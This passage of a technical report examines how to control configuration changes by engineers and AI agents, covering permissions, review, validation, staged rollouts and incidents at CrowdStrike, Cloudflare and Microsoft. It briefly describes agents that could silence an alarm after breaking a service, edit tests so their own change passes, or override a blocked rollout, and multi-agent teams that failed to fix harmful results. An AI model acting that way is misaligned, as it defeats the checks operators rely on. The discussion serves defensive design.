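Many tasks don't require an agent to change anything. Kiro, the Amazon tool involved in that outage, now also investigates alarms for the team that runs Kiro's own service. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The agent gets read-only access by default, with credentials that the system creates for each session and limits to the task. The system refuses requests for administrator access.

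One team gives its agent different amounts of freedom for different actions. Only people can close an incident ticket or change its severity, and a person must review any adjustment to an alarm threshold. In one case, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, and the agent posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes later. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do.

This account comes from the product's maker, and diagnosis is unusually well suited to read-only access because most of the work is looking things up. An agent that adjusts settings needs write access. The example is still useful for companies that give every agent its user's full access from the start, since most of what this agent did needed far less access.

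Some permissions are risky only in combination. An agent that can change both the checkout timeout and the alarm for failed payments could cause a failure and silence the alarm. The company should give those two permissions to different agents, and neither agent should be able to grant permissions to itself or to other agents.

### Where reviewers should spend their time

If agents at the shop make 400 changes a day and an engineer spends two minutes approving each one, the approvals take 13 hours and 20 minutes. Two minutes is also too short to find out which programs read a value or how many connections the database has left. If the ratings require approval for only 20 changes, the engineer can spend 15 minutes on each and finish in five hours.

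Whether the shop is safer depends on how many of the harmful changes are among those 20. Suppose two of the 400 are harmful, and an engineer spots 14% of harmful changes in two minutes, roughly the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose also that the engineer spots half of them in 15 minutes, which is a guess. Reading all 400 for two minutes each would catch an average of 0.28 harmful changes a day. Reading the selected 20 for 15 minutes each would catch more only if they included over 28% of the harmful ones.

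A random choice of 20 would include, on average, 5% of the harmful changes. The financial firms in the FCA's study did better than chance, but the changes they labelled as major still caused only about 19% of the incidents. On these assumptions, a team that chose which changes to review as the firms did would catch fewer harmful changes than a team whose engineer skimmed all of them.

A company can test its ratings before relying on them by calculating what share of its past incidents began with a change that the ratings would have sent to a person. If the share is low, it needs better ratings before it cuts back on review.

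The engineer could use the time saved to examine ten of the other 380 changes, chosen at random, which would take another two and a half hours. Most days the engineer would find no harmful changes, but over months these checks would show which kinds the ratings miss.

### A second agent as reviewer

A company short of reviewers might ask one agent to approve another's changes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several forms of review among agents, though not on configuration.

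In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. The data made it impossible to meet both, so the finished program showed which one the agents had favoured. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all using the same AI model.

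With the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the two least capable models, the gap was about five points or less. Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, whether each programmer had a separate reviewer, the programmers reviewed each other, or a manager reviewed everyone. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

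In another arrangement, the manager wrote down what the system had to do to be safe and made one agent responsible for the result, with authority to change any file. This raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 32 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. The difference may be because, in transcripts of their work, agents in ordinary teams were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program on real data or to fix a harmful result when they found one.

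The experiment is only indirect evidence about configuration review, because it measured how agents balanced safety against cost rather than how well they spot a bad setting, and it tested only Anthropic models. But the behaviour it found would be a serious problem in configuration review. An agent that sees its job as reviewing one diff could approve 12 database connections per server without checking what else uses the database.

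A company that uses a second agent to review changes should make it responsible for the health of the whole service. The reviewer needs read access to the live system and the power to block a change. An automatic reviewer can do well at a narrower task, as Anthropic's classifier did, but the commands it was tested on were plainly dangerous.

Two agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake. Somarouthu's team asks models from three providers difficult questions and collects more evidence when their answers differ. This should help, though models from different providers can still make the same mistake if they all read the same outdated wiki page.

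For now, a second agent is a useful check on changes that would otherwise get no review. There is too little evidence to let it replace the person who applies the most dangerous changes.

### What change-control rules require

Banks and other financial firms in the EU are not free to choose among the four positions. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them to ensure that all changes to their computer systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". (The act is also known as DORA but is unrelated to the research programme of that name.) The requirement covers changes to software, hardware, systems and security parameters, and does not distinguish between code and configuration or between people and agents. The act tells firms to base their procedures on a risk assessment, so they can check some changes more thoroughly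 than others. Some small firms follow simpler rules.

The European Union's technical standards under the act are more specific. A firm must:

- keep those who approve changes independent of those who request or carry them out
- have a procedure for abandoning a failed change or recovering from it
- document emergency changes, then assess and approve them afterwards
- work out how each change could affect existing security measures
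- give people and systems only the access they need, and make users identifiable at all times

A firm whose agents work under engineers' logins would have trouble meeting the last requirement. Under the standards, firms should also avoid combinations of access rights that someone could use to get around controls, which is a good reason not to let the same person or agent change both the timeout and its alarm.

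The requirements quoted here are less clear about when an agent may act alone. A firm could argue that it approved a class of small changes when it set the limits, and that each change within those limits needs no further approval. The requirements neither allow this nor rule it out, so a firm should ask its regulator before relying on the argument. A firm would also find it hard to call a second agent independent if the same team runs both.

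Aquilina (2026) gives the view of Malta's regulator in *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*. For major changes, he encourages firms to keep approvers separate from implementers, test rollback procedures and assess the risks of new technologies, including AI.

In the United States, federal agencies follow SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and many companies adopt it voluntarily. Under the control reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organisation decides which types of change it will control, then must review those changes, approve or reject them with security and privacy in mind, and keep records. CSF Tools' *CM* lists this control for systems where a security failure would do moderate or high harm, but not for low-impact ones. Even for low-impact systems, organisations must analyse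 each change's possible effects on security before making it.

An organisation under the NIST rules therefore has more room to let an agent make minor changes alone, if it decides in advance which changes count as minor. It must still restrict access. STIGViewer's *Access Restrictions for Change* advises that only "qualified and authorized individuals" should be able to initiate changes. "Individuals" implies people, and it is unclear whether an agent can qualify. NIST's rules on logs are easier to apply to agents, because they require each record to identify the individuals or other entities involved in an event. An organisation can satisfy both the access guidance and the log rules more convincingly if it gives each agent its own identity and makes a named, qualified person responsible for the agent's changes.

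## Checking a change before release

Automatic checks can reject a bad value before it reaches a reviewer or a customer, whether an engineer or an agent proposed it. The settings system should run the checks itself, so that a change made through a console or an agent's tool connection is checked the same way as an edit to a file. It should run the quickest checks first, so that a simple error, such as text where a number is required, is rejected without running half an hour of tests.

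The table shows seven checks of the shop's timeout change from 30 seconds to 3. The checkout program still has the fault that makes it resend payments unsafely.

| Check | Applied to the new timeout | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Format and type** | The setting needs a whole number, and 3 is one | Pass |
| **Allowed range** | The shop allows 1 to 60 seconds | Pass |
| **References** | The checkout program still uses a setting with this name | Pass |
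| **Code version** | Every server runs a version that reads the value in seconds | Pass |
| **Tests with the proposed value** | A simulated bank takes 5 seconds to answer, and the test counts the charges | Fail: the customer pays twice |
| **Preview** | One value changes in one service, for all customers | Nothing looks wrong |
| **Trial load** | The program starts and takes a payment from a bank that answers at once | Pass |

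Of the seven checks, only the fifth can stop the edit, and only if the shop has a test that simulates a slow bank. That test passes with the old limit of 30 seconds, so it could have run every day for years without revealing the fault.

### Format, range, references and versions

A format check rejects a missing bracket, a misspelt option or a word where a number belongs, but it misses any wrong value that is well formed. It is still worth having, even at a company that reviews every change. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) cites Facebook's finding that 42% of the configuration errors behind its high-impact incidents were obvious ones, such as typing errors.

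A range check with a minimum of £100 would stop the bank's £50 threshold, but somebody has to know the limits and write them down. HBase, a database for very large tables, had a setting that should have stayed between 0 and 1, but the program didn't enforce this. In a case that Sun and colleagues reproduced, changing it from 0.1 to 2 slowed the database down. The right limit can also vary by machine. Another HBase setting caps how many threads (tasks that run side by side) its web server may use, and the lowest value that works depends on the computer. A value of 5 failed on a machine that needed at least 6.

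A reference check looks for names of things that no longer exist, such as a deleted file, server or flag. Google's deletion of a Firebase flag in September 2026 passed the existing tests, but a reference check could have stopped it. The check can still miss a name that the program assembles while it runs, or one in an old version of an app on a user's phone.

A configuration file can also work with one version of a program and break another. Sun and colleagues found a configuration for Alluxio, a data storage system, that contained the value "Always", which the latest version accepted only in capitals. To catch this, a check has to compare the file with the version each machine is actually running. A check against the version each machine was supposed to run would have missed the problem with Knight Capital's eighth server.

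### Tests with the values that will go live

Programmers usually write tests with fixed configuration values, so a program can pass every test with a configuration that no live server uses. Sun and colleagues changed existing tests to read the proposed production values instead. They first had to identify the tests that depended on a particular value and would fail even if the new value was valid. They produced 7,974 tests from the test suites of five open-source systems, and checking a change requires running only those that use the altered setting.

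They then reproduced 64 real failures that users had reported. The unmodified tests caught 51, and this rose to 62 after the researchers adjusted some of the tests by hand, mostly by deleting a line that reset the value. In 13 of the 64 failures, a valid value exposed a bug in the code, as with Hadoop's security setting. The adjusted tests caught 11 of these. A tool that checks only the value cannot catch any of them, because the value is valid.

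The tests did worse on 1,055 errors that the researchers made up, missing 28.4%. In about three quarters of the misses, no test ran the affected code or measured the effect, which was often only a slowdown. In the rest, the program corrected the bad value or hid its consequences. The researchers had not adjusted any tests by hand for this trial, so its result is closer to what a company would get at first.

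Catching 62 of 64 failures is impressive, but the projects studied were mature and had thousands of tests to reuse. Only one of the 64 failures involved exceeding a resource limit, so the study provides little evidence about errors like the online shop's extra database connections.

Time is another constraint. With the slowest tests left out, checking one configuration file took about 2 to 48 minutes on average, depending on the system. At peak times Meta makes several sets of configuration changes per second, according to @Scale, so a company of that size has to choose its tests narrowly and run many at once. Google's engineers found that the usual way of testing small pieces of code did not suit configuration, which is more like data. They built a separate tool to test the configuration files for Borg, the system that runs Google's programs. Hundreds of engineers use the tool, according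 to SPLASH's *Configuration testing for Borg at Google* (2023).

An agent that proposes a value should not be able to edit that value's tests in the same change. Otherwise it could make the shop's test pass by changing the simulated bank to respond in two seconds.

### Previews and trial loads

A diff shows the edited line, while a preview shows which live machines will get a new value and what the change will create or delete. For the online shop's database, a good preview would show that the change needs 540 connections when the limit is 500. A trial on one server would miss this, because the database still has room for two more connections. But a preview cannot show how a program will behave with its new value, and reviewers can easily overlook a deletion in a long preview.

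In a trial load, the program that will use a new configuration file first reads it on a machine that serves no customers. This would have caught Cloudflare's oversized bot-detection file in November 2025. Cloudflare has since added a similar safeguard to its live system, which now rejects new data it cannot read and keeps using the old data.

A trial load can miss a bad setting if the program doesn't use that setting when it starts. Xu and colleagues studied the settings that control backups, error handling and other reliability features in six widely used systems. Depending on the system, the program didn't check 4.7% to 38.6% of these settings until it needed them. For example, Hadoop's file system can switch to a standby server when the main one fails, but it read some of the settings for the switch only at that moment. An error in one of those settings would go undetected until the main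 server failed, and the switch would then fail too.

At one storage company, errors of this kind accounted for 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the severe ones.

Xu and colleagues built PCheck, a tool that finds the instructions that will later use a setting and runs them at start-up without affecting the live system. It caught 29 of 37 errors the researchers had found in their own study and 15 of 21 (71%) that had caused past failures. The second result is the fairer measure because the first set of errors had inspired the tool's design. The checks took less than a second. However, PCheck detects only errors that make an instruction fail. The researchers say it cannot detect valid but unsuitable values, such as a timeout that is too short.

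### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program for companies' computers. Its sensor, the part installed on each computer, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the entire machine. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the sensor's code and, between releases, sends out "Rapid Response Content", files that tell the existing code what suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this content as "configuration data; it is not code".

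In February 2024, a new version of the sensor added detection of attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for this detection, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The sensor had no check to prevent it from trying to read a missing value.

The mismatch did no harm while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, because the sensor then did not read the 21st value. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard there. The new kind of content also passed a stress test, and the first few files sent to customers caused no trouble because they used the wildcard too.

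CrowdStrike sent out two more pieces of content on 19 July, at 04:09 UTC according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). One of them checked the 21st field for a specific value. The next time Windows reported communication between programs, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, reached memory beyond the end of the list and crashed the computer. The failure hit 8.5 million machines. Ten days later, about 99% of Windows sensors were online again.

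An automatic check, the Content Validator, had passed the file. It compared new content with the definitions file, which specified 21 fields. Engineers wrote the content using a form generated from the same definitions file, so the form and the validator used the same field count, which did not match the one in the program on customers' computers.

CrowdStrike treated code much more cautiously than content. Before releasing a version of the sensor, it ran functional, performance and stress tests, left the sensor running for long periods, fed it malformed data and put it through Microsoft's certification. When CrowdStrike introduced a new kind of content, it ran a stress test with one sample. It released later content of that kind without a staged rollout once it passed the validator. Microsoft's certification used only the content files current at the time, so it could not cover a file written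 months later.

Checking the content against the sensor's code, rather than against the definitions, would have shown that the content had 21 fields but the code supplied only 20. A trial on a single Windows computer would probably have revealed the error too. Reading the file did not cause the crash, however, so the computer would have had to keep running until programs communicated with each other.

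CrowdStrike fixed the failure at several points:

- The tool that builds the sensor now compares the number of fields with the number of inputs.
- The sensor now checks the length of the list before reading from it.
- Tests now look for something specific in every field.
- Each new piece of content gets its own test, followed by a staged rollout.
- Customers can choose when and where to install content.

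Any of the first three would have prevented the crash. The last two also protect against faults nobody has thought of, which is a good reason to use them even after fixing the known bug.

### Language models as checkers

Engineers have to write a format or range rule for every setting, and a large system has hundreds of settings. A language model can instead use a setting's name and description to check whether its value makes sense. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a tool called Ciri. Ciri gives a model a configuration file and a few examples of correct and incorrect settings, prompts it several times to find errors, and keeps the most common answer.

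The researchers compared eight models and tested the best five on the failures that Sun and colleagues had collected, leaving out the 13 in which the value was valid. The best model caught 45 of the remaining 51. The tests had caught 41 without the hand adjustments and all 51 with them. Ciri took 10 to 70 seconds per file, compared with 20 to 230 minutes for the tests, so an agent could run such a check while drafting a change.

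On a larger set of invented errors, the models did well with format and range, averaging about 0.8 on a scale where 1 means a checker catches every error and raises no false alarms. They scored about 0.3 on settings that conflict with each other or with the program's version. In one conflict they missed, a file set how often to renew security keys but left the security feature off.

The models also did better on settings that people often discuss online. A company's private settings don't appear online, so a model would have to learn about them from the company's code and documents. When Lian and colleagues gave one model a relevant piece of code, its score rose by only 0.03.

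The newest of these models date from early 2024. Current models can search an entire repository instead of receiving one excerpt, so they should do much better, especially on conflicts between settings.

Later research has mostly tested how well models repair configurations. In *LLMSecConfig* (2025), one model repaired 94.3% of 1,000 configurations for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many servers, while another repaired only 40.2%. In *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked to fix a server whose disk was unencrypted, but it turned off the server's public internet address and left the disk as it was. The new file was valid and arguably safer, so it would pass a format check, but running the original encryption rule again would show that the disk was still unencrypted.

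For this reason, researchers often combine models with fixed rules. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) runs a rule-based program before the model to fix problems that have only one right answer, and again afterwards to check the model's work. The study counts a repair as successful if the file is valid and no longer violates any rule, which doesn't establish that the service still works. *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark of 480 network configuration tasks, scores agents by how the network behaves, because comparing an agent's text with a single reference answer is a poor test of whether the network works.

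### Cloudflare's AI reviews

Cloudflare's AI reviewer checks new code against the Codex, a collection of more than 60 documents of written rules, each marked "should" or "must". Once Cloudflare approves a document, the reviewer starts commenting on violations. It can hold up a change only if the change violates a "must" and Cloudflare has separately decided to enforce that document.

In *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, Reimann reports that the reviewer flagged close to 230,000 violations in its first months and withheld approval over almost 16,000 of them, or about 7%. Reimann gives no figure for how many of these flags were correct or how many faults the reviewer missed.

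Cloudflare's claim that the rules would have prevented its two outages in late 2025 is also untested. It rests on comparing the faulty code with rules that engineers wrote with those faults in mind. The company could test the claim by mixing the two faults with several hundred ordinary past changes and checking whether the reviewer finds them and how much else it flags. The claim is weaker for December's outage than for November's because the December bug was old, and a reviewer of new changes would have caught it only if the rule had existed when the code was written.

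Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that gave small edits the least scrutiny. A large change went to as many as seven specialised AI reviewers, and another agent combined their findings. A change of ten lines or fewer normally went to one general reviewer, and the combining agent used a cheaper model. Changes to security-related files always got the full review. The system also skipped most files generated by programs.

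This saves money, since the lightest review cost 20 cents on average and the fullest $1.68. That may be sensible for code, but for settings it would send the change from 30 to 3 to the weakest reviewers. A company that copies the design should choose the level of review by what a setting can affect, and spend the extra $1.48 when every customer depends on it.

Cloudflare acknowledges that its reviewers have difficulty assessing how a change affects other systems. A reviewer can point out that a change alters how programs exchange data, but it cannot confirm that engineers have updated every program involved. Neither of the 2025 outages began with an edit to the faulty code, so a company also needs to check changes that might expose faults in existing code.

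### False alarms

Claude 3 Sonnet, the best-balanced model in Lian and colleagues' study, caught 85% of the faulty files, and 75% of the files it flagged were faulty. Half the files in the test contained an error, so it also flagged about 28% of the sound ones. If the shop makes 400 changes a day and two are harmful, the same rate would produce about 113 false alarms daily. *SENTRY* (2026), which concerns change control in financial institutions, reports that reviewing a change request takes 10 minutes on average. At that speed, reviewing the false alarms would take almost 19 hours a day.

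Newer models probably raise fewer false alarms, but the calculation matters for any checker. When harmful changes are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. At a rate of 1%, the shop would still get four false alarms a day, twice the number of harmful changes.

Checks that run the program can be much more precise. Xu and colleagues tried PCheck on 830 configuration files from public forums and mailing lists, and it reported 282 real errors and three false alarms. Sun and colleagues found no false alarms in 92 files.

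Both results depend on what counts as an error. Two thirds of PCheck's 282 errors were values that did not fit the researchers' computers, such as a path to a missing file, but were probably correct on the computers they came from. In Sun and colleagues' trial, 76 of the 85 values that failed were correct on their original machines. The researchers reasonably counted these as errors, because the files would not have worked on the test machine. But a company whose test machines differ from its live servers would see them as false alarms.

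Engineers learn to ignore a check that is usually wrong. Cloudflare's first attempt at AI review produced a flood of vague suggestions, and the company improved it mainly by telling the reviewers what not to report. It also set the system to favour approval, so a single warning does not normally block a change. In the first month, engineers overrode the system on 288 of 48,095 proposed changes (0.6%). The low rate suggests that the system rarely interfered with urgent work, but engineers may also have accepted some mistaken findings because making the edit was quicker than arguing.

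A company can let precise checks block a change and use noisier ones only to give advice or call in a person. For example, a broken reference should stop a change automatically. If a model flags a timeout as possibly too short, that is a good reason to run the slow-bank test, but not to block the change automatically.

### When author and checker make the same mistake

The number of code changes proposed each week at Cloudflare rose from about 5,600 to more than 8,700 as its engineers adopted AI tools. AI now often helps write a change and then reviews it. The review adds much only if the author and reviewer tend to miss different errors. If each overlooks half of all errors, a quarter get past both when their misses are independent, and half do when they miss the same ones.

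*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the effect of adding a second AI model as a reviewer. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a model from another developer found 56.7%, or 21 more errors. But two reviews by the other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A small, cheap model from another developer was no better than the original. The study supports trying a second strong model, but it has a single author and did not test configuration, so it is too limited to show how much a second model would help with configuration changes.

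A model from a different developer is not a fully independent reviewer of an agent's change. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate. Better models may therefore miss fewer errors, but more of the errors they do miss may be the same ones.

Giving the reviewer information that the author did not use may help more. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no outside statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself. For the shop's timeout, that statement could be "a customer must never pay twice for one order." A reviewer who has it has a reason to check what happens after a timeout, and can turn the statement into a test.

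The outside statement that a validator checks changes against also has to be correct. CrowdStrike's validator used a definitions file that gave the wrong number of fields for the program customers were running.

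## Releasing a change in stages

Some bad changes, such as CrowdStrike's faulty file, get through every check before release. A staged rollout limits how many people they reach before someone notices.

The process is a loop:

1. Choose a canary, such as 10 of the shop's 1,000 servers, and give it the new value.
2. Compare the canary with machines that still have the old value.
3. Wait long enough for harm to appear.
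4. If the canary is healthy, apply the change to a larger group and repeat. If not, reverse it.

The canary has to resemble the machines that will get the change next. Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 hit only websites on its older proxy, so a canary made up of websites on the newer one would have looked healthy. Choosing machines at random helps, as does including every region, software version and type of hardware. Many companies start with employees or free customers because a failure there does less harm. But an online shop's employees may rarely pay with foreign cards, so they would not notice if those cards stopped working.

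Engineers compare the two groups over the same minutes because conditions change during the day. If the bank slows down at noon, payments fail on all 1,000 servers. Someone who compared the canary at noon with the same machines at 9 a.m. would wrongly blame the new value.

The comparison can also miss harm that spreads beyond the canary. Suppose the new value makes the ten canary servers send so many queries that they overload the database all the servers share. Every server slows down, so the two groups look the same. A rollout therefore also needs an absolute limit, such as a rule that stops it whenever more than 1% of all payments fail.

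### How much harm the stages prevent

The number of requests that fail because of a bad change is a sum over the stages it passes through:

failed requests = sum over stages of (requests per minute × share of traffic × failure rate × minutes exposed)

Take a service that receives 1 million requests a minute, and a change that makes 30% of the requests it touches fail.

| Release | Calculation | Failed requests |
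|---|---|---|
| **Everywhere for 131 minutes** | 1,000,000 × 30% × 131 | 39.3 million |
| **1% of traffic for 23 minutes** | 10,000 × 30% × 23 | 69,000 |
| **1% for 30 minutes, then 10% for 10 minutes** | 90,000 + 300,000 | 390,000 |

The bad configuration in Google's Firebase failure was live for 131 minutes. Limiting the change to 1% of traffic and stopping it after 23 minutes would have prevented more than 99.8% of the failures. The smaller share of traffic would have reduced them 100-fold, and the shorter time almost sixfold again.

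In the last row, engineers miss the fault during the first stage and notice it ten minutes into the next. More than three quarters of the failures happen in those ten minutes. If the rollout had jumped from 1% to 50% instead of to 10%, there would have been 1.59 million failures in total, so the size of each step matters as well as the size of the canary.

The formula assumes that all failures are equally bad and that they stop when the change is reversed. Neither was true at Knight Capital, where a few orders caused an enormous loss. The formula also assumes that the fault appears during a stage. The shop could try its 3-second timeout on ten servers for a whole Tuesday and see nothing wrong, because the bank takes 5 seconds only on busy Saturdays.

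### How small a fault a canary can reveal

Some requests fail even when nothing is wrong, so engineers have to decide whether a few extra failures in the canary are due to the change or to chance. Suppose 0.1% of requests normally fail and the new value raises this to 0.2%. The number of requests needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the normal error rate and p₂ is the rate with the change. The 7.85 comes from two common choices. The test raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless changes, counting differences in either direction, and it detects a real difference of this size 80% of the time (its "power"). With these rates, n is about 23,500.

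| Error rate with the change | Requests needed in each group | Wait if the canary gets 10,000 requests a minute | Wait if it gets 100 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | About 20 | Under a second | 12 seconds |
| 1% | 1,060 | 6 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 2.4 minutes | Almost 4 hours |
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 2 hours 45 minutes | 11 days |

A canary reveals a severe fault almost immediately, even at a small company. A slight fault can take days to detect, and a small company may have to choose between a larger canary and a longer wait. These waits are minimums because they assume the fault starts causing harm as soon as the change reaches the canary.

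Rare faults are even harder to detect. Suppose a fault strikes one request in 100,000, and the canary receives 10,000 requests a minute for 30 minutes. The fault would hit three of those 300,000 requests on average, with a 5% chance of hitting none. Three failures would be hard to spot among the 300 or so that happen anyway. Engineers would notice them only if the monitoring counted that kind of failure separately, for example as a crash nobody had seen before. Once the change reached everyone, the fault would hit 14,400 requests a day.

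### Watching a rollout continuously

The test above works if engineers choose the number of requests in advance and check the result once, after collecting them. During a rollout, though, they want to stop a bad change as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so they check repeatedly. Each extra check makes a false alarm more likely. If they apply the 5% test at ten equally spaced times, about 19% of harmless changes will fail at least once.

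A sequential test allows repeated checks of the results. A simple version for the same error rates keeps a score that starts at 1. Each failed request doubles the score, because a failure is twice as likely at an error rate of 0.2% as at 0.1%. Each successful request lowers it by about 0.1%, because success is slightly less likely at the higher rate. The system reverses the change if the score reaches 20.

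If the change is harmless and the error rate stays at 0.1%, the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the rollout lasts and however often anyone checks. Five failures in quick succession are enough to pass 20, so the rollout of a change that breaks 30% of requests would stop after about 17 requests. If a change raises the error rate to 0.2%, the rollout would stop after roughly 8,500 requests on average.

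This version requires knowing the normal error rate. If the bank had problems, the score would climb even if the change was harmless, so a practical test also uses results from unchanged machines. This complicates the calculation and usually requires more requests. Engineers still need a minimum wait before widening the release, since a low score after two minutes may only mean that the harm has not started.

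### Cloudflare's Snapstone

At Cloudflare, the team that owns a service defines what counts as a healthy release, how the rollout should proceed and what to do if it fails. Cloudflare says some services need longer waits, while others stop a rollout at a lower error rate even though this causes more false alarms.

Snapstone extends this method from software to configuration. It bundles a change into a package, releases it gradually while monitoring the network's health, and reverses it automatically if the network's health worsens. The package can contain a data file, such as the one behind the November 2025 outage, or a flag, such as the one behind the December outage. According to Cloudflare, teams could already release configuration gradually, but each had to do a lot of work to set it up, so gradual release was used unevenly. Now a team that identifies a risky setting can put it under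 Snapstone without building its own rollout system.

Cloudflare has also split some services into separate copies for different groups of customers. One copy of Workers, which runs customers' programs, serves only free customers. New versions go there first. The company updates the least critical copies faster and more often than the most critical ones. During one week in the spring of 2026, it started more than 50 Workers deployments, often before the previous one had finished.

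Cloudflare says that if November's bot-detection file went out today, the system would catch it after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. This is believable because a file that crashes the proxy is about the easiest kind of fault to detect with a canary. The example is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch slight or delayed faults.

Snapstone is for Cloudflare's internal changes. When the company set out its repair plan in December 2025, customers' changes to their settings still spread worldwide within seconds. Customers value that speed, but their changes can also expose old faults, as happened at Microsoft.

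### Meta's configuration canaries

Meta's engineers originally ran canaries by hand. @Scale gives the example of a developer who puts a new value on one of a service's 12 machines, waits, and compares that machine with the other 11. If that machine's measurements get worse, the developer removes the value, which limits the harm to a twelfth of the service's work. The developer has to know which services read the value and which measurements matter for each one.

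At Meta, each service has a test plan called a "canary spec". It specifies which machines to use, what share of them should get the new value, how long to wait and what counts as healthy. A system called AutoCanary looks up which services read a changed value and runs their specs at the same time. If any spec fails, AutoCanary blocks the change.

Under this rule, false alarms become more likely as specs are added. In a hypothetical example from @Scale, a safe change has an 86% chance of passing three specs. When three more services are added, the chance of passing all six specs falls to 23%, mostly because one of the new specs is unreliable. Skipping that spec raises the chance to 76%.

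Meta built Canary Spec Doctor to find unreliable specs. It repeatedly runs each spec on a change to a configuration that no program reads, so every failure is a false alarm. AutoCanary skips specs that fail too often and uses them again when they recover. This cut the average failure rate of individual canary runs to less than a third. However, Meta later had one large incident that a skipped spec might have caught.

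Meta's AutoCanary protects more than 80% of the services whose failure could cause a large incident. After Meta doubled the system's coverage, the share of its large incidents triggered by configuration changes fell. This is encouraging, but other protections Meta introduced around the same time may also have contributed, and the account comes from an engineer on the team.

The method can be useful at much smaller companies. The shop could put a change that affects nothing through its usual rollout 100 times and count the reversals. Ten reversals would mean that about one harmless change in ten fails the rollout, and the engineers could repair the monitoring before asking agents to rely on it.

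### Azure Front Door, October 2025

Azure Front Door's outage on 29 October 2025 disrupted Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites, according to InfoQ (2025). Front Door already released configuration in stages, but the bad configuration passed every stage.

*Azure Front Door*, by three Microsoft managers (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), gives the fullest explanation. A protection system called ConfigShield sent each customer's change to a test group, then to a canary, then to larger and larger parts of the network. Before each step, it checked error rates and delays and rechecked the earlier groups for signs of trouble. The whole rollout normally took five to ten minutes.

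On each server, the fault developed in this order:

1. A main process loaded the new configuration.
2. The processes that handle visitors' requests started using it.
3. The server reported success, so ConfigShield could continue.
4. The main process cleared away old data in the background. A latent defect in how it tracked which data was still in use made it crash.

The health checks covered the first two steps and passed correctly, because nothing had gone wrong yet. The crashes came after the configuration had reached the entire network. By then ConfigShield had also saved it as the last known good, which should be the most recent configuration known to have worked, so the automatic rollback would have restored the configuration that was causing the crashes.

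A longer wait at the canary stage could have caught the fault if it had given the clean-up time to run. Microsoft lengthened the waits and added stages. It also made the servers finish all their processing before reporting success, which Tiwari and colleagues expect will reveal any fault of this kind within ten seconds at every stage. Making harm appear sooner is the better remedy where possible, because engineers rarely know in advance how long to wait.

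Microsoft also planned to run a process called the "Food Taster" on every server to load each new configuration first. This process handles no visitors' requests, so if it crashes, the server can keep using its old configuration.

The extra safeguards slowed the spread of changes through Front Door. By December 2025 a change took about 45 minutes, though Microsoft expected to shorten this once the Food Taster was running. Microsoft now tells customers to allow up to 20 minutes. A customer who wants to block an attacker may wait two to four times as long as before the outage.

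Front Door had also failed on 9 October 2025, for a different reason. ConfigShield had stopped a bad configuration from spreading, but engineers then cleaned up the affected customer's data by hand, in a way that bypassed the protection. The bad data spread past the canary and triggered a separate latent defect. Availability problems affected about 6% of the service in Europe and 16% in Africa. Microsoft has since changed its tools so that clean-up work goes through the same stages as any other change.

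A blocked change looks like an obstacle to anyone trying to finish a task. An agent with permission to override the block might do so, as the engineers did in this earlier failure, so it should not have that permission.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, millions of people lost access to their e-mail in Outlook and to other Microsoft services. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). A July software update to the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365 had introduced the latent defect behind the outage. ABC News reported that Microsoft said AI agents were not responsible.

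Microsoft rolled out the update much more slowly than Front Door's, over several weeks, and saw no problem. The update then ran worldwide for more than three months. In a preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the company said earlier load tests had missed the fault because they used only older, weaker hardware, which was less prone to it.

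Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes three conditions that together exposed the defect:

- Some of the gateway servers were out of service.
- Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the gateways that Outlook used.
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

Each was normal, and Microsoft says that even the combination would have done no harm without the defect. The preliminary report put the missing capacity at nearly 14%, which means that each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic even before the Teams traffic arrived. (That report blamed an unrelated problem the day before for the lost capacity, while the final one blames planned maintenance.)

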